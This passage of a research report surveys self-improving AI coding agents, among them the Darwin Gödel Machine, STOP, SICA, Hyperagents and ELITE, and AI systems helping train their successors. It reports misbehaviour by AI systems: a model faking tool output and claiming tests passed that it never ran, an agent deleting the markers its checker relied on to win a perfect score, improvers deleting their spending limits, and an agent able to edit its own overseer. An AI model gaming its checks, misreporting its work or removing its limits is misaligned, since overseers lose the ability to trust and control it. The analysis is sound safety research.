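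1. The software picks a parent from the archive. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
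4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The software discards the rest.

The weights favour strong agents without ruling out weak ones. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After four working children its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice the 0.047 of an agent that solves 20% and has no children. Keeping weaker versions was useful, because two of the final best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

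In the second step, o1 analyses each parent's logs, using a prompt that the researchers wrote. This is explained in the paper's appendix. The main text describes each parent as analysing its own logs, which makes the step sound more like self-improvement than it is. o1 also receives the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so it could in principle pass answers to the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

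People also set the benchmark, the rules for keeping the archive and the formula for choosing parents. The agents could rewrite how they solved problems and edited code, but not this selection process.

### What 80 rounds achieved

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, with hidden tests for each fix. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in six languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained the ability to edit single lines or exact strings, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one, all of which are familiar techniques. The final SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source scaffold that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but fell short of the best commercial systems.

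The Polyglot results also show how much luck can inflate a score. The best agent improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but its gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
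| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Each edit builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive did the most damage. Without it, a bad edit carries over into every later version, so errors amplify across versions instead of steps. The archive lets the system return to an earlier version, much as a saved copy of a file does within a task.

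The third row is the most relevant to recursion. An editor that never improved still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the progress could have come from an ordinary search through scaffold designs. Letting improved agents do the editing added at most the other 11 points.

### A perfect score from a broken check

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, without calling the tool, when its input was very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

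Each new agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, with one point for not faking tool use and the rest for using real tools throughout. To detect faking, the scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A checking program then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool's output.

The run lasted 150 rounds. One version scored 1.67 by legitimate methods, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker could then no longer detect invented results, and the model could go on inventing them.

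This is reward hacking, but it may not have been deliberate. Comments in the new code describe a switch to a more structured log, so the agent may have broken the check by accident while making that change. Either way, this version got the top score, so anyone choosing by score would have deployed it.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents and report that gaming was more common when it was visible. Hiding it did not prevent gaming, because the checker relied on markers from code that the agent could edit. A log written outside the agent's code would have closed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the main coding experiments.

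### What other systems allow an agent to change

An earlier system had already removed its own limits. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a task, a scoring function and a first solution, asks a model for better solutions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve:

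Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the frozen model, and û is the average score of the solutions an improver produces on sample tasks. When the researchers put spending limits in the first improver's prompt, later versions deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

STOP's average performance on a pattern-finding puzzle rose over three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the same loop can make a scaffold better or worse depending on the model it uses. One improver developed with GPT-4 also did better than the original on five new tasks. It scored 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

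STOP edited one program for solving small algorithmic problems. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a coding agent that can edit its own entire codebase. In each round, the best version so far writes the next one. On 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12 to 14.

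SICA gained little on mathematics and science questions that depend mainly on reasoning. Its initial scaffold averaged 76% on two such tests, while o3-mini, one of the models it used, scored 87% and 79% on its own. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's crude reasoning aids interrupted the model's own reasoning. SICA also has an overseer, a model that checks the agent about every 30 seconds and can cancel a run. The agent could edit the overseer's code, so a new version could in principle have weakened its own supervision.

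SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on the assumption that a version with a good score will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) found that a version's score often does not match how well its descendants perform. The paper's system instead evaluates a version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of tasks but its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

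*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that, for each clade, the method draws a plausible success rate at random from the range that the test results support, then expands the version with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being chosen. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, someone who knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The actual system only estimates that value from a limited number of tests, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

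Live-SWE-agent changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem. Ren and colleagues describe it as the first software agent to do this in real time. By their definition, the new tools count as self-improvement only if they persist after the task ends.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agent rewrite the procedure that improves it. They point out that getting better at coding may help an agent edit its own code, but getting better at writing poetry would not. They therefore combined the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits in one program that could rewrite both. On Polyglot, the program rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. On predicting which research papers a conference would accept, it reached 71.0%, compared with 63.0% for an existing human-designed scaffold.

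In November 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* introduced ELITE, a method that improves an agent without using any benchmark scores. In each round, ELITE proposes seven changes and makes each in a separate copy of the parent agent. The software discards copies that fail basic checks, such as whether the code compiles. The model then reads the remaining copies and combines the compatible ideas in one child. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. With the same model and starting agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%.

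ELITE still depends on checks of a simpler kind. When the researchers removed them, the final score was 59.4%, slightly below the starting point.

| System | What it may edit | What judges an edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory) | All its software | A proof of higher expected reward | The hardware |
| STOP | The improver program | Average score on sample tasks | Model, tasks, scoring |
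| SICA | The agent's codebase | Benchmark scores, cost and time | Model, scoring formula, selection rule |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | Benchmark score and ability to edit code | Model, benchmark, archive rules, parent selection, prompt for proposing features |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's codebase | Test results across a version's descendants | Model, benchmark, selection rule |
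| Live-SWE-agent | Its scaffold, mainly tools, during a task | The agent, as it works | Model |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the procedure that improves it | Scores on tasks in several fields | Model, tasks, evaluation, and parent selection in the main experiments |
| ELITE | Permitted parts of the agent's codebase | Basic checks and the model's reading of the code | Model, checks, order of steps |

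### Better improvers or only better coders

Liu and colleagues' test for recursion requires agents to become better at making improvements, not only better at coding. These abilities are hard to tell apart in the Darwin Gödel Machine because its benchmark measures coding, and an agent also edits its own scaffold by writing code.

There is some evidence that its later versions were better at improving agents. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit, so improved agents evidently broke their own code less often. Together with the 11-point difference in final scores, this suggests recursive self-improvement. But although both runs had the same number of rounds, the full run cost about $22,000 and the comparison run about $10,000. Because the budgets differed, the comparison does not meet Liu and colleagues'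 test.

The hyperagent experiments come closer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first let hyperagents improve at judging papers and designing rewards for training robots. The researchers then froze the resulting improvement procedures and gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each comparison used five runs.

| What the researchers carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
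|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 points |
| Only the agent that does the task | 10.0 points |
| Only the improving procedure | 62.0 points |
| Both | 63.0 points |

This is the best evidence so far that a system can become better at improving agents, and that the skill can carry over to a new subject. The new procedures added features, including a record of each version's score and notes on what had gone wrong. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two subjects, gained nothing when moved to the third.

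However, much of the 62-point gain may come from fixing the format of the agent's answers. The starting agent scored zero because that format was wrong, not because its model was unable to grade mathematics. Even so, the original procedure usually failed to fix it in 50 rounds.

The advantage also shrank over longer runs. When the researchers let the whole system rewrite itself for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64.0% and those without it reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

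The gains are therefore recursive only in a limited sense. Some later versions are better at making improvements, but nobody has shown a series of versions in which each makes a larger improvement than the last. In one ELITE run that the researchers examined closely, the first accepted edit raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points. Part of that slowdown may come from the benchmark, since an agent at 86.7% has only eight of the 60 tasks left to solve. The frozen model may also limit how high the score can go.

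### Weak starts, reused tests and high costs

Large gains are easier when the first agent is weak. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an editor that could only replace whole files, so a better editor was an obvious improvement. SICA cancelled any attempt that took more than five minutes, and Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that this limit probably lowered its starting score. Much of SICA's early progress came from working faster.

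Two experiments suggest that stronger starting agents still improve, but by less. ELITE raised the score of mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, running on Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% (43 tasks) to 83.3% (50 tasks) on the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Hyperagents started from a human-designed mathematics grader and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Both gains are useful, but much smaller than the doubling or tripling that the earlier papers reported.

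A second objection is that repeated testing on the same tasks produces a scaffold that suits those tasks and little else. ELITE tested this by taking the agents that had improved on SWE-bench Pro and running them on two other benchmarks. The figures below are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
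| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The objection looks right for the two Gödel machines, which gained about 27 points on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that guided them, and almost nothing elsewhere. But fitting the test cannot be the whole explanation, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, and it never used a score from any of them. The starting scaffold probably suited SWE-bench Pro badly, which left more to fix. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, both Gödel machines gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers ran each only once.

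The original Darwin Gödel Machine results are mixed too. The best SWE-bench scaffold scored 59.5% with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting scaffold scored 19.0% with the same model. The best Polyglot scaffold added only about one point when the researchers moved it from o3-mini to either of two Claude models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, which overstates the Polyglot result.

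The SICA and Darwin Gödel Machine results are from 2025 and used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much a scaffold can add to a current model. SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a useful measure. OpenAI concluded this in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These problems distort comparisons between scaffolds that use the same model less than they distort absolute scores, since any leaked problems were available to both scaffolds.

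Cost was a serious objection in 2025. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and $22,000, and SICA's 15 rounds cost about $7,000. A company could have paid an engineer to add a better file editor for that money. By November 2026, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in the ELITE paper took 43 hours and about $45, with a cheaper model and fewer tests. ELITE itself took about five hours and $8. Cost no longer limits this kind of self-rewriting to well-funded laboratories.

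## Can self-rewriting run away while the model stays frozen?

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds while their models stay frozen have made large gains and then slowed down. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, and they also describe mathematically when an agent's progress has to slow. They conclude that freezing a model's weights limits how good an agent can eventually become but does not keep its progress steady until then. Both claims rest on assumptions that nobody has measured.

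### Why bounded gains must shrink

Suppose a score V measures the quality of an agent's work from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The agent starts at V₀, and each round of revision t adds a positive gain ηₜ. After T rounds, the score is:

V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1

Subtracting V₀ from both sides gives:

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀

The total gain over any number of rounds cannot exceed 1 − V₀, the room for improvement at the start. If the agent keeps improving forever, its gains must therefore shrink towards zero. At most (1 − V₀)/c rounds can gain c or more. For example, an agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at least 0.05 in no more than 16 rounds, and at least 0.01 in no more than 80.

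This rule is elementary and applies to anything with a maximum score, including a student retaking an exam. It doesn't determine when the large gains will come, so an agent could gain almost nothing for 50 rounds and then 0.3 in the next.

### What a frozen model rules out

Real agents usually stop improving well before they reach a perfect score. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues explain this with the reachable set, which contains every change an agent could make to its work with its present model and scaffold. If the set stays fixed, the agent can't score higher than the best result those changes can produce, B, so its total gain from a starting score of V₀ is at most B − V₀. The agent can keep gaining at a steady rate only if the set keeps growing, and even that may not be enough, because a new tool might allow only trivial improvements.

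They then apply this to an agent with frozen weights W and a scaffold it can rewrite, under two assumptions:

1. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set without any change to the weights.
2. There is a best quality, V*(W), that the agent cannot exceed with any scaffold the model can construct.

The agent must therefore level off at or below V*(W), and only new weights or a new model design can raise that limit. But an agent that has levelled off may not have reached the limit. Suppose V*(W) is 0.9 and the agent's first scaffold limits it to 0.5. The agent starts at 0.4 and gains 0.05, 0.03 and then 0.01, and an observer decides that it has stalled. Then the agent writes a tool that raises the scaffold's ceiling to 0.8, and it gains 0.2 in the next round. The weights never changed, so checking them would have given no warning.

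The researchers illustrate the first assumption with an agent stuck on a flaky test, one that sometimes fails when nothing is wrong. The agent can't tell whether the test failed because its latest fix is bad or because the test is unreliable. It writes a short script that isolates the problem, then keeps the script and uses it in every later round. The agent can now check fixes it couldn't judge before.

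Current agents build tools like this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, in a setup that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. For longer games, it wrote small software libraries.

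It is hard to say exactly when an agent's reachable set has grown. Writing a test is ordinary programming, but running it can work like gaining a new tool, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish the two. An auditor could list an agent's tools and still not know whether the latest one had expanded the reachable set.

They also prove that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best single agent's ceiling and no higher. This applies to the highest score an agent can reach on any task, but picking the best answer can still raise the average score. Suppose one agent can solve only the odd-numbered tasks in a set and another only the even-numbered ones. Each solves half, but a reliable test that picks the better answer each time would let the pair solve them all.

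### What happened when agents kept revising

In the bug-fixing experiment, gains shrank as the theory predicts. After each attempt, the researchers ran the project's tests and recorded the share that passed. The first two rows below show how much each revision added, on average, to the best score so far. The other rows show how many of the runs that still had failing tests improved in that round.

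| | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Average gain, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Unfinished runs that improved, Sonnet | 41.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
| Unfinished runs that improved, Haiku | 15.5% | 6.5% | 8.9% |

The revisions did little damage. Among agents that saw which tests still failed, at most 2.9% of attempts in any round lowered the score, and far more left it unchanged. These loops were mostly wasteful, but the low rate of damage is reassuring about the risk of errors building up in this kind of work. The evidence covers only four rounds on bugs with reliable tests.

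The decline doesn't show that the agents were approaching a ceiling. The loop stopped as soon as a bug was fixed, and from then on that bug counted as a gain of zero. The number of unfinished Sonnet runs fell from 113 to 49 out of 275 between the first and third revisions. Sonnet's rate of improvement still fell in the last two rows of the table, which leave out the finished runs, so the added zeros don't fully explain the decline. The remaining bugs were also harder. An agent whose ability never changed would show the same pattern if it fixed the easy bugs first, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can bend METR's curve.

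Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session was a series of commits (saved sets of changes) made less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added or deleted per commit fell as the session went on. In a fitted model, each commit was about 77% of the size of the one before.

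They then looked at 9,395 sessions by programmers at the same company in 2021 and 2022, before AI tools were in use there. Commits in those sessions shrank at a similar rate, each to about 86% of the size of the one before. People tend to make the big changes first and polish afterwards, so the pattern in the AI sessions needs no explanation specific to AI. A commit's size is also a poor measure of its value, since a one-line change can fix a serious fault.

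A more specific prediction failed. If a stronger model has a larger reachable set, more of what it writes should survive to the end of a session. But the ratio of net change in lines to total lines added or deleted was about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and the weaker Claude Sonnet, possibly because developers gave Opus different or harder work. The model mattered a great deal in the bug-fixing experiment, where every model had the same tasks. Sonnet passed every test on 71% to 75% of the bugs and Haiku on 29% to 38%, depending on the feedback they received.

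This evidence shows that revision under a nearly fixed scaffold levels off, as most people would have expected. None of it involves an agent that set out to rewrite its scaffold, so it does not show whether a changing scaffold can restart the gains, which is the more important question.

### The experiment that would test the theory

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that could, but they did not run it. It would use one frozen model with four scaffolds:

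- **S0:** the agent has no tools.
- **S1:** it can run tests.
- **S2:** it can also search the code.
- **S3:** it can also write tools and keep them for later rounds.

All four would work on the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain in each round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Comparing coverage at the same k would help show whether a scaffold makes new tasks solvable or solves the same tasks sooner.

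If the theory is right, coverage will plateau under S0, S1 and S2, with a higher plateau where the added tools extend the agent's reach. Only under S3 could the plateau rise during a run. If coverage is the same under all four scaffolds, the first assumption fails for these scaffolds, and checking only the model misses nothing.

Coverage is an imperfect proxy for the reachable set. In the flaky-test example, the agent may have written the correct fix in an early attempt and discarded it because the test wrongly failed. An outside scorer would count that attempt as a success, so the script that later allowed the agent to recognise the fix might add little to coverage. The experiment could therefore underestimate the effect of tools that improve an agent's judgement.

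Existing results partly support the first assumption. *Self-Harness* (2026) kept the model, tools and budget fixed while a system edited the rest of the scaffold. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks that had not guided the edits. GLM-5 gained the most, with its success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, rising from 44.4% to 85.0%. But a success rate can rise because the agent solves new kinds of task or because it solves familiar ones more reliably, and these scores alone don't distinguish the two.

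### Why a ceiling may not make an agent safe

A ceiling protects people only if it is below the level at which the agent could do serious harm. Suppose a hacking agent succeeds in 20% of its attacks, would become dangerous at 50%, and has a ceiling of 90%. A single scaffold edit could take it from 20% to 60% without violating the theorem, and it might then keep improving until it levels off at 90%. Nobody has measured the ceiling, V*(W), for any model, so a developer can't say whether it is above or below the danger level.

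"Frozen" also has to cover more than the agent's own weights. An agent with internet access and a budget could write a tool that sends difficult questions to a stronger model. Its own weights would stay the same but no longer limit the quality of its work. A scaffold that can train new weights also escapes the limit, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge.

The assumption that quality has a maximum matters even more, because whether progress levels off can depend on how quality is measured. Suppose two rounds of scaffold edits raise an agent's reliability at each step of a task from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. Reliability can't exceed 100%, and the second round adds only a tenth as much as the first. But if errors are independent and go uncorrected, the length of task the agent can complete half the time grows about tenfold with each round.

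Both descriptions are accurate, but task length is often the better guide to what an agent could do in the world. A long cyberattack, for example, may succeed only if hundreds of steps go right. Proving that accuracy gains must shrink gives little assurance about how long an attack an agent could carry out.

The same problem affects the criterion itself. If a score cannot exceed 1, equal gains cannot continue forever, even if the reachable set keeps growing, so the escape that the theory describes is possible only on a scale with no maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect progress to slow on such scales too, because an agent will overfit to a fixed set of tests and run out of useful changes. These arguments are reasonable, but the theorem does not cover them. Even if gains do shrink, their total may have no ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually add up to more than any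 given number, although the total grows so slowly, reaching only about 7.5 after a thousand rounds, that few people would call it running away.

Endless acceleration seems unlikely with a frozen model, because the same model has to generate every improvement and will probably use up its best ideas. Sudden jumps are much more plausible, since a single edit produced most of the gain in one ELITE run. For safety, such a jump may matter more than whether the process could go on forever.

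### How much scaffolds add in practice

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare different improvements by how much more training compute would have been needed to get the same result. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an added technique as a plain model trained with compute C′, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

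Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Many involved extra training, so these figures don't measure the effect of scaffolds alone. Of the three scaffolding methods in the main table, only agents had enough data for an estimate. On a test of short programming problems, one agent matched the gain from more than ten times the training compute, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. These estimates are based on 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

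A clearer recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in which GPT-6 Astra built its maze programs. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two main scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses features the model's developer designed for that model. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories.

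| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra are the best that ARC Prize recorded with each scaffold. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives both results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score depended on the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%.

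GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Even with reasoning turned off, the model scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard scaffold. Keeping its earlier conclusions evidently helped it more than extra reasoning about each move.

These results do not show an agent improving itself, since people designed both scaffolds. The standard scaffold may also have held the model back by discarding its reasoning, in which case the adapter mainly restored an ability the model already had. But anyone who had tested GPT-6.2 Astra only in the standard scaffold would have underestimated it by about 30 points. Because one setup has now reached 100%, the benchmark cannot measure further gains from a better one.

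The differences are not always this large. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. But in *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents write their own tools during each task and found a gain of only 3 to 5 points on the full set of 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

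### Whether stronger models gain more

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the frozen model to limit how much scaffold changes can improve performance, which suggests that stronger models should gain more. The evidence for this varies with what the scaffold requires of the model.

| What the model had to do | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Write its own tools while fixing bugs | GPT-5-Nano: 44% to 14% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 62% to 76% |
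| Design a process for improving another agent's instructions | Qwen3.5-27B: 30.7% to 49.2% | GPT-5.5: 30.7% to 65.3% |
| Use a ready-made scaffold on very long inputs | Qwen3.8-27B: 0% to 38.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60% to 68% |

The first row comes from Xia and colleagues. GPT-5-Nano often failed to understand why it should make a tool and got stuck in a loop. Claude fixed seven more bugs, but the test had only 50. On the full set of 500, four stronger models gained between 3.2 and 4.8 points, and the strongest gained no more than the weakest. The experiment is good evidence that a weak model can do badly when it has to build its own tools, but it doesn't show that the benefit keeps growing with ability.

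For the second row, *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) tested how well models could improve the written instructions for a small frozen model, Qwen3.5-4B, which then answered mathematics questions. The improving model either followed a fixed procedure or decided for itself what to test and change and when to stop. GPT-5.5 did slightly better when it chose its own process, scoring 65.3% compared with 61.3% for the fixed procedure. The mid-sized Qwen3.5-27B did worse, at 49.2% compared with 58.9%. When Qwen3.5-4B had to choose its own process for improving its own instructions, it could not produce any valid action. The ordering was the same on a second benchmark.

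GPT-5.5's success also depended on the loop, which gave it test results to learn from. When it rewrote the instructions once without testing them, relying only on the knowledge in its weights, the small model's score fell from 30.7% to 27.4%.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite this study in support of their theory, but it also exposes a gap in it. The same frozen model answered the questions every time, so the differences in performance came from the skill of the model that wrote the instructions. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found the same thing with whole scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 with a scaffold it had built for itself, and by more with scaffolds from stronger models. The most a model can achieve with its own scaffolds may therefore be well below what it can achieve with another model's. A model that looks safe because it is bad at improving itself could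 become much more capable when a better model builds its scaffold.

Ready-made scaffolds tend to help weaker models more. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which supplied the third row, GPT-5.6 Sol gained less than Qwen3.8-27B, only partly because it had less room to improve. Its best scaffold removed a fifth of its remaining errors, while the best one for Qwen3.8-27B removed almost two fifths. Scaffolds could also do harm, and one cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to zero on a task that involved finding pairs of equivalent programs.

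*Beyond the Model* (2026) found a similar pattern in software repair. A more elaborate scaffold added about 6 points for Qwen3-Max but only 2.7 for the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The study suggests that very weak models can't make good use of a complex scaffold, while strong ones can solve many problems without one.

Weaker models often benefit most from a ready-made scaffold, because it gives them help they might not have been able to provide for themselves. In self-rewriting, the model has to invent that help, which favours stronger models. Tests of self-rewriting with an older model are therefore likely to underestimate what a newer model could do with the same freedom.

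## What changes when AI systems help to build their successors?

An agent that rewrites its scaffold still runs on the same model, whose weights limit how capable the agent can become. An agent that helps train a new model can raise that limit. Both agents edit files, run programs and read the results, but in the second case the files contain training code and the programs produce new weights. If the company then runs its agents on the new model, they start the next round of work with a different level of ability.

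Agents can write the training code, run small experiments to compare training methods, or generate examples for the new model to learn from. They can also write the tests that help people decide whether the new model is ready.

A person can read a scaffold edit line by line and undo it within minutes, but people have to judge a successor model mainly by testing it, because nobody can read billions of weights that way. However, training a large model takes much longer than editing a scaffold, which leaves more time to notice a problem.

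### One small system that trains its successor

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, built a complete loop of this kind around Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. It alternates between changing the model's instructions and changing its weights:

1. The model attempts a research task, such as testing a trading strategy, using a workflow. This is a written plan that divides the job among copies of the model and sets out what each must report.
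2. The same model compares the result with the best one so far, explains which is better, and revises the workflow. The system repeats this for about ten rounds.
3. The model carries out each task 18 times with its best workflow, and then ranks the results.
4. The software takes the records of the top 15 runs, removes the workflow from the main agent's prompt, and trains the model on them.
5. The new model takes over as worker, judge and workflow designer, and the process starts again.

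In the first cycle, training used 119 records from eight tasks and took about 19 hours on six specialised chips. People designed the procedure, and another model, GPT-5.5, wrote the tasks.

The researchers completed two cycles. They used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as outside judges, and neither model's verdicts went into the training.

| Measure | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
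|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won against the original on three new tasks | – | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Agreement with the outside judges | 73% | 91% | 93% |
| MLR-Bench (research papers), score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Papers delivered on MLR-Bench | 31 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Average score of delivered papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
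| Runs that used sub-agents without being told to | 1 of 110 | 48 of 110 | 87 of 110 |

The first successor was also better than the original model at improving workflows. When the original model carried out workflows from both versions, the judges preferred the results of the successor's workflows 64% of the time. This comes close to Liu and colleagues' test for recursion, because the same model carried out both sets of workflows. However, each version had developed its workflows with its own worker and judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill at designing workflows.

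The gains were narrow. The score on MLR-Bench rose because the model finished more papers, but the papers were no better. Results on software bugs fell slightly, though the drop could be noise.

Some of the improvement also came from delegating without being asked, more than from a new ability. The original model could already delegate, but it almost never did unless asked. When Lee and colleagues told both the original model and its first successor to organise a team, the successor won 53.5% of comparisons across 11 tasks, compared with 62.4% without that instruction.

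### What Anthropic's own figures show

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at the company in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. They also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They warn that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

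Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large effect. If each line of code is worth as much as before, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. It is doubtful that each line is worth as much, because when code takes less effort to write, people write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

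Claude does best when someone else has set a measurable goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is a poor guide to how much faster the company could train a full model. It is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

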